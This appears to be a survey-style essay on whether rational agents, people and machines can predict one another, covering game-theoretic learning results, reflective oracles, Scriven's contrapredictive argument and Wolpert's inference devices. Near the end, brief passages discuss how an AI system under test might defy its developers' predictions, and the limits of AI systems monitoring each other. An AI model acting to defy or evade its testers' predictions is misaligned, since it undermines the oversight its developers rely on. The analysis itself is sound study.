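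Greater intelligence doesn't give players a grain of truth about each other. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, considers every environment that a program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. But no program can compute AIXI itself, so an environment containing a second AIXI isn't among those it considers. Two AIXIs would therefore have no grain of truth about each other, and nothing guarantees that they would learn to predict each other. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, but when two equally powerful agents face each other, neither can be.

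In papers of 1997 and 2005, John Nachbar proved that the difficulty is more general. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise the result as a conflict between four conditions on the set of strategies that the players use and consider possible:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
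- Caution and symmetry: if a strategy is in the set, so are simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with the names of the actions swapped.
- Purity: for every strategy in the set that randomises, there is one in the set that doesn't, and that only takes actions to which the first gives more than some minimum probability.
- Consistency: each player always has a strategy in the set that is a best response or very close to one.

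The theorem applies to repeated games where no action is always at least as good as the others, and where a player who has to announce a definite action first does worse than one who replies. Matching pennies is such a game, but the prisoner's dilemma isn't, because defecting is always better in a single round.

A sketch for matching pennies shows why the conditions contradict each other. Consistency means that Even has a nearly best response in the set, and purity means that the set also contains a version that never randomises and is about as good. Suppose Even uses that version. Caution and symmetry allow Odd to use the same strategy with heads and tails swapped, so that Odd always shows the opposite side and wins every round. But learnability means that Even comes to predict Odd's moves, so Even should win nearly every round by responding well, which contradicts Odd winning them all.

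### The game with prizes

These results leave open the possibility that some cleverer set of beliefs, or some method of learning other than Bayes' rule, would work. In 2001, Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in certain games nothing would. They changed matching pennies so that the players win treats instead of money:

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
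|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | Odd buys Even an ice cream cone | Even buys Odd a coke |
| **Even shows tails** | Even buys Odd a bag of chips | Odd buys Even a milkshake |

The players know how much they like each treat and how much they dislike paying, but they don't know this about each other. Their tastes never change. They play once a day and see each other's choices.

Suppose first that two players care only about the current day and that each can predict what the other intends to do. If Even is certain to show heads, Odd foresees it and is certain to show tails. Even foresees that and also shows tails, which contradicts the assumption that Even would show heads. Any other choice made with certainty leads to a similar contradiction. Both can predict correctly only if at least one of them randomises and the other predicts the probabilities.

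A rational player randomises only when both options are exactly equally good. If heads is better by even a tiny amount, they show heads for certain. Suppose that Odd values chips at 1.02 and a coke at 0.97, and that buying a cone costs Odd 1.00 and buying a milkshake costs 1.01. If Odd thinks Even will show heads with probability p, the two options are equal when

−1.00p + 1.02(1 − p) = 0.97p − 1.01(1 − p),

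which gives p = 0.5075. Odd will randomise only if Odd's forecast is exactly 0.5075. A forecast of 0.5074 makes heads strictly better, and 0.5076 makes tails strictly better.

Nothing makes Odd's forecast equal that exact number. Odd bases the forecast on starting beliefs and on what both players have done so far. After ten days there are 4¹⁰ possible records of play, or about a million, so Odd has at most about a million possible forecasts. Odd's tastes could have been any real numbers in some range. If they were drawn at random from that range before the game began, the probability that the number they require is among those forecasts is zero, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of matching any of a million numbers chosen in advance. The same is true on every later day. So on any given day neither player randomises, and at least one is making a bad forecast.

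This argument depends on Odd's forecast being independent of Odd's tastes. Foster and Young justify this on the grounds that Even can't see Odd's tastes and can respond only to what Odd has done. Odd's tastes therefore give Odd no information about Even that isn't already in the record of play.

James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 to show that players who care only about the current round can't learn an equilibrium that requires randomising. Foster and Young extended it to players who look ahead. That case is harder because patient players might settle into non-random patterns that depend on each other's past moves, and they might be able to predict those patterns at least some of the time.

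### The theorem

Foster and Young start with a two-player zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Before play begins, they add a small random amount to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous distribution on the interval from −λ/2 to λ/2. Both players know the distribution, but each knows only the amounts added to their own payoffs. The players then repeat the resulting game forever, seeing every action. At every point, each player maximises their expected discounted future payoffs, given their forecasts.

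In round t, let p_t be the probabilities that a player forecasts for the opponent's actions, and let q_t be the probabilities with which the opponent really chooses them. The player learns to predict if the average squared error goes to zero:

(1/T) × [sum from t = 1 to T of |p_t − q_t|²] → 0 as T grows.

This has to hold for almost every course the game could take. Because q_t is the opponent's strategy, a player facing an opponent who tosses a coin has to predict the probabilities, not which side comes up. Mistakes are also allowed if they become rare enough. A player who forecasts badly only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on still learns to predict, but one who makes an equally bad mistake every hundredth round doesn't.

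The theorem is that if λ is small enough, then for almost all draws of the payoffs, the probability is one that at least one player never learns to predict and that play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. Both conclusions hold for every set of starting beliefs, every discount rate and every learning rule that uses only the observed actions.

For matching pennies, the proof runs roughly as follows.

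1. Suppose both players had some chance of learning to predict. Then at some point in some game, both would almost certainly make nearly correct forecasts for the next m rounds, where m can be as large as we like.
2. From that point on, neither could expect to win much. Each can limit the expected loss to about λ/2 a round by tossing a fair coin, and the two players' payoffs in any round add up to no more than λ. Since their forecasts are nearly right, they can't both be expecting large gains, and neither can be expecting a large loss. Each therefore expects at most a small multiple of λ.
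3. If Even were nearly certain to show heads in the next round, Odd would foresee it. Odd could then show tails, win almost the whole prize and toss a fair coin ever after, which would bring in more than a small multiple of λ. So Even must be randomising, and so must Odd. Repeating the argument shows that both randomise in all m rounds.
4. A rational player who does this must be indifferent between showing heads m times in a row and showing tails m times in a row. But if we raised both of the player's payoffs from heads by the same tiny amount, heads would become strictly better. Indifference therefore requires one exact value, which has probability zero. There are only countably many possible records of play, so the probability is still zero when we add them all up.

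Play cannot come close to equilibrium, for the same reason. In every equilibrium of such a game, both players randomise in every round, but rational players almost never do.

Foster and Young also derive a broader corollary. If normally distributed random amounts are added to the payoffs of any finite game, with any number of players, there is a positive probability that someone never learns to predict. This is because a normal distribution can produce arbitrarily large values, so with some tiny probability it turns any game into something like matching pennies. But if the random amounts are small and the original game is a prisoner's dilemma, that probability could be too small to matter.

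### How much the theorem shows

Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still see regular averages. In matching pennies, if both players assume that the opponent will keep to their past frequencies and choose the best response, each shows heads about half the time in the long run. This matches the game's equilibrium, although neither player ever plays the equilibrium strategy. Nash suggested interpreting equilibria as averages of this kind in 1950. A regulator might therefore be able to learn how often a machine would do something, even if the machine's opponent could never predict its next move.

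The standard for a correct forecast is also demanding. Suppose Even correctly works out from the record of play how likely each of Odd's possible tastes is, and concludes that Odd has a 50 percent chance of showing heads next. No one with Even's information could do better, but the real Odd has particular tastes and is certain to show one side, so the forecast is a failure by the theorem's standard. This failure lowers Even's expected payoff very little, because a forecast of 50 percent makes both options almost equally good.

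In other cases, failing to predict the opponent leads to heavy losses. The theorem shows only that at least one player fails, and it allows any beliefs, including ones that never change. Suppose Even is permanently convinced that Odd shows heads 60 percent of the time. Given that belief, it is rational for Even to show heads every day. Odd soon learns to predict this and wins every time. This is consistent with the theorem because Even never learned to predict Odd. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a machine that predicts everything a person does while the person fails to predict the machine.

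Exact optimisation looks like the least realistic premise. Suppose the random amounts in the payoffs span a range of one cent. If both players toss fair coins, each can predict the other's probabilities perfectly and loses at most half a cent a round compared with the best response. Players who don't care about half a cent can therefore avoid the problem. A machine could easily be built to ignore such small losses, and most people probably already do. The theorem also assumes that players learn only from observed actions, so it doesn't cover programs that can read each other's code.

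### Reflective oracles

Even exactly rational players can have a grain of truth if they have a device that resolves the circularity of predicting each other. In computing theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it may not be able to compute. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. Given a program T, an input x and a number p, a reflective oracle answers whether T will output 1 on input x with probability greater than p. T may also consult the oracle, and it may be the same program that is asking.

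This could create a paradox, because a program could ask the oracle whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, and then output the opposite of the oracle's answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering "1" or "0" at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong. In general, the oracle has to answer correctly when the true probability is above or below p, but it may answer at random when the two are equal. If T might run forever without producing any output, the oracle can also divide the missing probability between 1 and 0 in any way.

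With such an oracle, a program can find a best response even when its opponent is trying to do the same. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 1, and the program's expected payoff is 0.7 from heads and 0.4 from tails. It queries the oracle on whether a second program, built to output 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65, does so with probability greater than one half. The answer is yes, so the first program shows heads. If the two expected payoffs are equal, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may answer at random, which makes the program randomise between two equally good options. Rational players in matching pennies need to randomise in this way, but Foster and Young's players almost never do, because their expected payoffs are almost never exactly equal.

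Leike and colleagues used the idea to construct a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. The set contains every strategy that an ordinary program could carry out, along with the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the set itself. A player whose beliefs cover this set can therefore face another such player without having ruled out that player's strategy.

### When the players don't know the game

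Leike and colleagues were mainly interested in agents that have to learn what game they are in as well as whom they are playing. They showed that a grain of truth isn't enough to make such agents approach an equilibrium. In their example, two agents are playing matching pennies without knowing it. The one that wins by matching repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by changing its strategy, but each starts out almost certain that any departure from its routine would bring a payoff of zero forever. Since its routine wins some rounds, neither ever tests this belief, and they never approach an equilibrium.

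The remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to how probable it currently thinks each one is, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes it try actions it would otherwise avoid. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents do this, then for any ε, the probability that each one is within ε of a best response approaches one. The result covers any game that a program can run, with any number of players, and the agents need not know at first that the others exist.

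This result is weaker than it first appears. The agents learn only about situations that arise, so their strategies for other situations may be poor. The proof also compares each agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent whose experiment has done permanent damage still counts as playing well if it makes the best of what remains. Caution about irreversible actions kept the agents in the example from learning, but such caution is often wise in the real world.

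### The fuller solution

The 2016 paper also stated that its strategies meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions when the players know the game. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its three authors, found that the paper contained neither a proof of this nor a construction of the set of strategies it needed, and they supply both. In their version, Bayesian players who know their repeated game, and whose beliefs cover every strategy that a program with the oracle could carry out, approach an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. This happens because their beliefs come to make the two sides equally good, even though the players don't set out to randomise.

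Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out because the set of strategies lacks purity. Wyeth and colleagues prove the lack of purity with a strategy that works through a list of all programs. In round t, it uses the oracle to find what program number t would do, and does the opposite. Any strategy in the set that never randomises is somewhere on the list, say at number 500, so in round 500 it takes an action that the new strategy has no chance of taking. The theorem's other three conditions all hold.

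They avoid Foster and Young's theorem in a different way. Their players assign a positive probability to each strategy on a countable list, and a countable list can't cover payoffs that could be any real number. Exact ties also no longer depend on luck. Some programs on the list never finish, and the oracle assigns their output. This can shift the players' forecasts enough to make two options exactly equal when the players need a tie.

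A real machine seems closer to Wyeth and colleagues' assumptions about payoffs than to Foster and Young's, since a computer stores payoffs with a limited number of digits. It is much further from Wyeth and colleagues' assumption that players have a reflective oracle. No computer could have one, because no program can give all of the oracle's answers exactly.

A program can, however, approximate such an oracle in the limit, producing guesses that eventually get as close as we like to the right answers. In the method Leike and colleagues describe, the program lists all possible questions and guesses answers to the first k of them, with a precision of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs mentioned in those questions for k steps, using the guesses wherever they consult the oracle. If the results contradict the guesses, it goes back and tries others. Otherwise it moves on to k + 1. Each stage has only finitely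 many guesses to try, so each answer eventually settles. But nobody can tell when an answer has settled, so a player using this method would never know whether its current forecast was any good.

All the players must also use the same oracle. Reflective oracles differ in how they break ties and treat programs that never finish, so players who consulted different ones could disagree about what each of them would do. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Copies of one AI system might also share an oracle, but a person and a machine meeting for the first time would have no such basis for sharing one.

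### Agents that predict themselves

The players in these models treat their own choices as separate from the world they are trying to predict. Meulemans and colleagues, mostly at Google, dropped that separation in November 2025. Each of their "embedded" agents forms beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. It predicts its own next action the same way it predicts everything else, so it can treat that action as evidence about what others will do.

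This matters most when agents are alike. Suppose an agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, and believes that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability s. If it cooperates, it expects 2s. If it defects, it expects s + 3(1 − s), or 3 − 2s. It therefore expects more from cooperating whenever s is above 0.75, and two exact copies would both cooperate and get 2 each. The standard objection is that the other player's choice doesn't depend on the agent's, so defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does. Philosophers call the first way of reasoning evidential decision theory and the second causal decision theory, and have argued about them for decades. Meulemans and colleagues favor evidential decision theory for agents of this kind.

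The agents also favour simple explanations, meaning universes that a short program can generate. A universe with two copies of one agent takes a shorter program than a universe with two unrelated agents, because the program can use the same code twice. The agents therefore initially expect others to resemble them to some extent. They could infer this resemblance from behaviour, whereas programs like CliqueBot have to read each other's code before they cooperate.

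If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, these agents learn to predict what happens, but they don't necessarily approach a Nash equilibrium. Instead, they approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'. Some of those beliefs may never be tested. For example, an agent that always cooperates doesn't find out how its partner would have responded to defection. So even when the agents learn to predict what happens, Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion depends on how they reason about their own choices.

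To provide the grain of truth, the paper extends reflective oracles to embedded agents and also introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This is a single forecaster that averages over all programs of a certain kind, including programs that consult the forecaster. Meulemans and colleagues proved that one exists, though there may be several. The two devices have different drawbacks:

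| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | How likely is this program to output 1? | How likely is this to come next, averaging over all programs? |
| Programs that never finish | It assigns their missing probability arbitrarily | It leaves their missing probability out |
| Starting beliefs | Agents can have different ones | All agents share the same ones |
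| Planning | Agents can plan over an unlimited future | Agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead |

Limited planning causes a further problem, because an agent that looks only a few steps ahead has to rely on predictions of its own later behaviour. One proof that such agents approach an equilibrium requires these predictions to stay reasonably useful after the agent acts out of character. Meulemans and colleagues show that beliefs favouring short programs don't meet this requirement. They avoid the problem by using agents that plan further and further ahead over time.

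The theory does limit an agent's total prediction loss while it learns. If the agent's beliefs favour short programs, this loss is at most the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates its universe. An agent that forecasts 50 percent in every round of matching pennies, against an opponent whose moves are in fact certain, loses one bit a round. If the shortest program is one megabyte long, which is small for modern software, the limit is about eight million bits. The agent could therefore make useless forecasts for about eight million rounds without exceeding the limit. It might learn much faster, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

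## Proofs by self-reference: predictions that can be defied

Foster and Young's players fail to predict each other even though neither is trying to be unpredictable. Someone who wants to be unpredictable can simply find out the prediction and do something else. Several philosophers and mathematicians have used this idea to prove that nobody could predict certain behaviour, however much they knew. The proofs differ in whether the predictor has to reveal the prediction, and this difference is the source of much of the disagreement about them.

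### Holmes and Moriarty

In 1935 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later developed game theory with von Neumann, used a Sherlock Holmes story to attack the idea that people in an economy could have perfect foresight. Holmes flees his enemy Moriarty on a train from London to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent. The train's only stop on the way is Canterbury. Holmes expects Moriarty to take a faster train to Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury and escapes. If Moriarty had foreseen this, he would have gone to Canterbury. If Holmes had foreseen that, he would have stayed on to Dover, and the same reasoning can be repeated without end.

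In a passage quoted in Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017), Morgenstern concluded that more knowledge could not break this chain and only an arbitrary decision could. The paradox arises when both Holmes and Moriarty have perfect foresight. If only Moriarty has it, there is no paradox, because he catches Holmes every time. In an economy everyone would need perfect foresight, so Morgenstern thought that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium were irreconcilable.

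Uneasy Money argues that this wider conclusion is mistaken, following Friedrich Hayek's 1937 paper. Hayek argued that correct foresight is part of the definition of equilibrium rather than a cause of it, because people's plans can all succeed only if each person has correctly expected what the others will do. Players therefore can't all have correct foresight in a game with no equilibrium, such as the train game when they can't randomise.

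Von Neumann and Morgenstern allowed them to randomise in their book of 1944. They treated the chase as a zero-sum game with these payoffs to Moriarty:

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty goes to Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability p, his expected payoff is 150p − 50 when Holmes goes to Dover and 100 − 100p when Holmes gets off at Canterbury. The two payoffs are equal when p is 0.6. By a similar calculation, Holmes should get off at Canterbury with probability 0.6. They then meet with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) quotes the book's footnote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London.

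Each man can now correctly foresee the other's probabilities, but not which station the other will choose, and neither has a reason to change his own probabilities. The random draw is the arbitrary decision that Morgenstern thought was needed.

### Scriven's argument

A randomiser makes a person as unpredictable as a roulette wheel. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that people can do better than that. Suppose a predictor is trying to work out which of several options a person will choose, and three conditions hold:

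1. The person chooses rationally and is able to take any of the options.
2. The person wants to prove the predictor wrong, and the satisfaction of doing so is worth more than the difference between the best option and the worst.
3. The person knows all the information the predictor is using, and can work out what it implies before having to choose.

If the information implied that the person would choose option A, the person would work this out and choose something else, making the prediction false. So the predictor can't correctly infer the choice from that information, even if the prediction stays secret.

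Scriven calls such a person "contrapredictive". With n options, choosing at random surprises the predictor with probability (n − 1)/n, while reproducing the prediction and then defying it always works. The second method raises the chance of surprise by 1/n. This gain is one half with two options but only a hundredth with a hundred, so the second method is hardly worth the effort when there are many options.

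One objection is that such a person is predictable, because they will do the opposite of whatever the predictor expects. Scriven answers that an onlooker who knows the prediction can infer only that the person won't choose that option, which is not much information when there are many others. The person might also want to defy the onlooker, but if there are only two options and the two predictors disagree, one of them has to be right. In general, a person with n options can be sure of defying at most n − 1 predictors.

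Scriven also offers a demonstration that people are free to defy predictions. Someone guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn left or right, and Scriven turns the other way. There is an even chance that the guess matches what an all-knowing predictor would have said, so after ten rounds the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024. This is good evidence that people can defy predictions they hear, but much weaker evidence that they can defy secret ones, since Scriven has to assume that people could work those out anyway.

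### Lewis and Richardson's reply

Lewis and Richardson challenge that assumption in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. The predictor must have enough time and computing power to finish the prediction. Otherwise, its failure shows only that this particular predictor lacked the resources. The person must also have enough of both to finish reproducing the prediction. Scriven assumes that the predictor and the person can both have enough at once, which Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise.

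To predict what the person will do, the predictor has to work out the result of the person's calculations, and to defy the prediction, the person has to work out the result of the predictor's. Suppose that working out the result of someone else's calculation always takes one step more than the calculation itself. A side that can take a million steps can then work out the result of any calculation by the other side that takes fewer than a million. The side that can take more steps therefore finishes and the other doesn't, and if their limits are equal, neither finishes.

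Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be a person whom that predictor can't predict. Scriven wanted to show that there could be a person whom no predictor can predict. This stronger claim doesn't follow, because a predictor with more computing power might be able to predict the person the first one couldn't.

Scriven could try to avoid the problem by letting the person put off choosing for as long as necessary. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. Each would have to wait for the other to finish, so neither would ever finish. Scriven's third condition also includes a deadline, which rules out such a person unless they can calculate infinitely fast.

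So Scriven is right that the three conditions make a correct prediction impossible, but Lewis and Richardson correctly object that we have no reason to think a fully equipped predictor and such a person could both exist. Their objection matters a great deal for machines, since one side may have a million times the computing power of the other. But it doesn't apply if the predictor has to announce the prediction, because a person who hears "you will turn left" can turn right without calculating anything.

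### A device that does the opposite

That last case doesn't require human psychology. Suppose a simple box has a red light, a green light, and a slot for predicting which one will turn on. The box shows red if someone enters "green" and green if someone enters "red". Anyone who has to enter a prediction will be wrong, whatever they know about the box.

Rummens and Cuypers write the problem as an equation in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009). Let P be the prediction and A the action. A correct prediction requires P = A, but the box is built so that A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution.

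The predictor may nevertheless know exactly what will happen. Suppose its program tells it to enter "green" whenever it can't find a correct answer. It can work out that it will enter "green" and that the box will show red. If it writes "red" on a hidden slip of paper, that prediction is correct. But entering "red" in the slot would make the prediction false.

Rummens and Cuypers use this distinction against Scriven, who concluded that the available information must either contain a falsehood or imply no prediction. They reply that in a deterministic universe, full information about the past does imply what the person will do. An observer outside the universe could infer it, because that observer's prediction would not affect anything. A predictor inside the universe has to produce a physical prediction, which may help cause the action.

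They also reject the objection about computing power, arguing that extra speed doesn't help if the predictor has to reveal its answer at a fixed time before the action. This is correct for announced predictions, but they also say that it makes no significant difference whether the person hears the prediction or has to reproduce it, which seems wrong. The box only has to read one word to defy an announced prediction, while someone who wants to defy a secret one has to reproduce all of the predictor's computation, and may not be able to.

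### When an announced prediction can be right

Some announcements come true even though people react to them. Scriven discusses Herbert Simon's result on election forecasts. Suppose a candidate would get 60 percent of the vote with no published forecast, and each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 lowers that vote by half a point. A forecast of 60 would then produce a vote of 55. But a forecast of about 56.7 produces a vote of about 56.7, so the pollster can publish it and be right.

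This works because the vote changes smoothly with the forecast. In Scriven's counterexample the vote jumps, because a quarter of the candidate's supporters switch sides as soon as any forecast shows the candidate winning. A forecast above 50 percent then produces a vote of 45 percent, while a forecast of 50 or below produces 60, so no forecast is right. To make a correct forecast, the pollster also has to know how voters would have behaved without one and how they will respond to it. Scriven adds that a single rich voter who wanted to defy the pollster might be able to learn the same things and spoil the prediction.

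Smoothness also matters when the prediction is a probability, because a person can defy every such forecast only by following a rule with a jump in it. Scriven claims that a person can defy these forecasts as easily as definite predictions. If the predictor says that the person will choose from the first half of the options r percent of the time, the person can do so 100 − r percent of the time. But this fails when r is 50, because the forecast is then correct. Reflective oracles avoid contradiction in a similar way, by answering at random. The person could defy every forecast by never choosing from the first half if r is 50 or more, and always doing so if it is less.

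### Ismael on deterministic worlds

The box seems to conflict with determinism. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of every particle and all the forces acting at one moment, and could therefore calculate the whole future. If someone built such an intelligence and made it enter its prediction in the slot, it ought to be right because the past fixes the future, and it ought to be wrong because of how the box works. Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, gives a resolution in two parts. (Ismael is a philosopher, not the Ismail who proved the theorem about superhuman machines.)

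First, determinism doesn't imply that anything inside the universe could be such an intelligence. In Newton's physics, no list of past events settles what happens next, because something not on the list might interfere. We would also have to know that the list was complete, and nobody inside the universe could establish that by collecting more facts.

Relativity makes the limit easier to see, because no influence travels faster than light. To be certain what the box will do in an hour, a predictor next to it would need to know the present state of everything within one light-hour. But information from the edge of that region takes an hour to arrive, so the predictor wouldn't have everything it needs until the box was already lighting up.

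The second part is that the prediction is one of the causes. To predict the box, the predictor must first predict its own prediction, which then gives it a reason to change that prediction. Ismael calls this an interference effect. Such effects are negligible when someone forecasts the tides, but they can be large when people find out what others expect of them.

The second part seems much more important for machines that people might build. We can predict an ordinary electrical box very reliably without surveying everything within a light-hour, so the first part rules out only absolute certainty. According to the second part, a predictor would still fail even if it had all the relevant information.

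Interference can also help a predictor. A machine asked "what answer are you about to display?" can't get the answer wrong. Ismael thinks decisions are like this. When you decide to go for a walk, you make a prediction that helps bring about the walk. An AI system that tells a customer "you will enjoy this film" may likewise make its forecast more accurate.

### Wolpert's inference devices

David Wolpert, who proved the no-free-lunch theorem for optimisation with William Macready, developed a more general theory of such limits in a series of papers. It covers any system that answers questions about the world it is part of. *Impossibility Results in AI* explains that this includes systems that predict the future, reconstruct the past, observe the world or control it.

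An inference device has a setup, which includes the question it has been asked, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. It is like a machine with a dial for choosing the question and a lamp that lights up for "yes". In Wolpert's definition, the device infers a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about its value, there is a dial position at which the lamp gives the right answer in every possible universe where the dial is in that position.

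No device can infer everything. For example, a machine that turns its lamp on for "yes" and off for "no" cannot correctly answer the question "is your lamp off?", because the lamp would have to be on exactly when it was off.

Two devices are distinguishable if any position of one dial can occur together with any position of the other. Wolpert proved that two distinguishable devices can't both infer each other's conclusions. Suppose machines A and B could. Then:

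1. A's dial has a position for the question "is B's lamp on?". With the dial there, A's lamp is on exactly when B's is.
2. B's dial has a position for the question "is A's lamp off?". With the dial there, B's lamp is on exactly when A's is off.
3. Because the devices are distinguishable, both dials can be in these positions at once. A's lamp would then be on exactly when it was off, which is impossible.

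The proof doesn't depend on computing power, physical laws or whether the universe is deterministic, so more powerful hardware can't get around it. Neither machine has to be trying to defy the other, because Wolpert's definition requires each to answer both a question and its opposite, which creates the conflict that Scriven got from the person's motives.

The theorem allows A to always infer B's conclusions while B sometimes fails to infer A's. Scriven had similarly concluded that, under certain conditions, at most one god could be omniscient. The theorem may not apply if the two machines aren't distinguishable, for example if some mechanism stops the dials from ever being in the two conflicting positions together.

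The standard is also strict, since a single possible error violates it. Two AI systems that monitor each other can't both be infallible about what the other will report, but they might both be right in nearly every case that comes up. According to the survey, Wolpert's limits also have probabilistic versions, and others later extended his work and concluded that nobody could completely model the universe from inside it.

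### The predictor theorem of July 2026

*Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (Altman, 2026) presents a theorem about a numbered list of programs, though its title suggests a limit on all prediction. Each program reads strings of zeros and ones of a set length and answers yes or no to each string. The lengths for the first four programs are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. A program is "active" if it answers yes to at least one string. The task is to identify, for each program, the set of all strings to which it answers no if it is active, or the empty set if it isn't.

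A "predictor family" is a procedure that takes any number i and produces a program that answers yes to exactly the strings in the i-th set. Altman's theorem is that no such procedure exists.

The proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs. Given any computable method of turning one program into another, some program behaves exactly like the program that the method turns it into. The proof then goes as follows:

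1. Suppose a predictor family exists. Change each of the programs it produces so that it always answers yes to the string consisting only of zeros.
2. By Kleene's theorem, some program on the list behaves exactly like the changed predictor for that same program.
3. This program answers yes to the string of zeros, so it is active. The correct predictor must therefore answer yes wherever the program answers no.
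4. But apart from the string of zeros, the program gives the same answers as its predictor. So it answers yes to every other string exactly when it answers no, which is impossible.

But the assumptions contradict each other. Altman assumes that every program on the list finishes on every string of its length. There are only finitely many such strings, so a predictor can run the program on all of them, check whether it ever answers yes, and reverse its answers. For example, if the program for strings of length two answers yes only to 01, the predictor finds that the set is 00, 10 and 11. This would take impractically long for longer strings, but the theorem concerns only whether a procedure exists. Since one does, the theorem is false under that assumption.

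Kleene's theorem needs a list of all programs, including those that never finish. Altman's list can't both include and exclude them. The paper also uses the predictor theorem to derive that P and NP are different, which is a famous open problem in computer science. Since the predictor theorem fails, so does this derivation.

The predictor theorem can be repaired by allowing programs that never finish and requiring the predictor to answer every question. The same proof then works, but the result is closely related to Alan Turing's 1936 theorem that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will finish.

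Even the repaired theorem describes a predictor that must be right about every program and every string, and that has no deadline. Real predictors, such as a bank's model of who will repay a loan, deal with a limited range of cases and make mistakes.

Kleene's theorem adds to Scriven's argument by letting a program use its own code. For any predictor that always gives an answer, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and does the opposite of the prediction, without anyone having to announce it. But the program takes longer to run than the predictor does, so another predictor with more time could run the program to the end and see what it does. The argument therefore shows that every predictor has someone it can't predict, which Lewis and Richardson were prepared to grant.

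### Machines predicting people

A company that uses an AI system to predict its customers will normally keep the predictions secret. The customers don't have the company's data and couldn't repeat its calculations if they did, so they fail Scriven's third condition and none of these proofs applies to them. If Ismail's assumption of Strategic Unpredictability means only that people are free to depart from a prediction, it doesn't help the customers either, because they may never do so.

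People can still protect themselves by choosing at random, and this works better when they have more options. In one of Scriven's examples, from the Cold War, a defender can properly protect only one city and has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack there. If the attacker picks one of two cities at random, the defender stops the attack 37.5 percent of the time. With five cities, this falls to 15 percent. But randomising is worthwhile only for someone who cares more about being unpredictable than about getting the best option, which may be true in poker or war but is seldom true when shopping.

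A company can also reveal its predictions by acting on them. If it raises the price whenever it expects someone to buy, a customer who notices can start to hesitate. Scriven points out that a predictor with secret information about someone should therefore save it until there is a lot to gain. If a machine followed this advice, people would learn little from its record in small matters about how well it could predict them in large ones.

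### People predicting machines

Scriven noted that it is simple to program a computer to defy predictions, and the red and green box hardly needs a program at all. So if a machine can defy the predictions people announce about it, that doesn't show that it is intelligent or that people have failed to understand it.

Developers who test an AI system before releasing it are usually in the stronger position. They can predict its output by running a copy with the same input and random numbers, and they can hide the result from the original. To defy the prediction, the original would have to work out what the developers had found, and they can limit how long it has to do so.

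The testers' advantage shrinks if they publish their predictions where the system can read them, if the system has more computing power than they do, or if they can't reproduce the situation in which it will act, such as a negotiation that depends on what a stranger says. But these are practical obstacles, and more secrecy or computing power would reduce some of them.

Less specific predictions are harder to defy. The box can defy an announcement of "red", but not one of "red or green". Scriven thought that knowing the range of things a person might do was more important for psychology than exact laws about which they would choose. Engineers can often set that range for an AI system. If a program has no means of sending money, they can safely announce that it won't send any, even if it reads the announcement and tries to defy it.

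## Undecidability, and arguments that a smarter agent cannot be predicted

Developers may want to know whether a program that can send money will ever do so. No single algorithm can answer such questions correctly for every program, and several writers have concluded from this that nobody could guarantee the safety of an advanced AI system. Others argue that people could not predict such a system simply because it would be smarter than they are. Both conclusions go further than the proofs behind them.

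### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No algorithm can do this. If a program H always gave the right answer, someone could write a program D that takes another program's code as input and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code. D then runs forever if H's output is that the program would stop, and stops if H's output is that it would run forever. When D is given its own code, H's output about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

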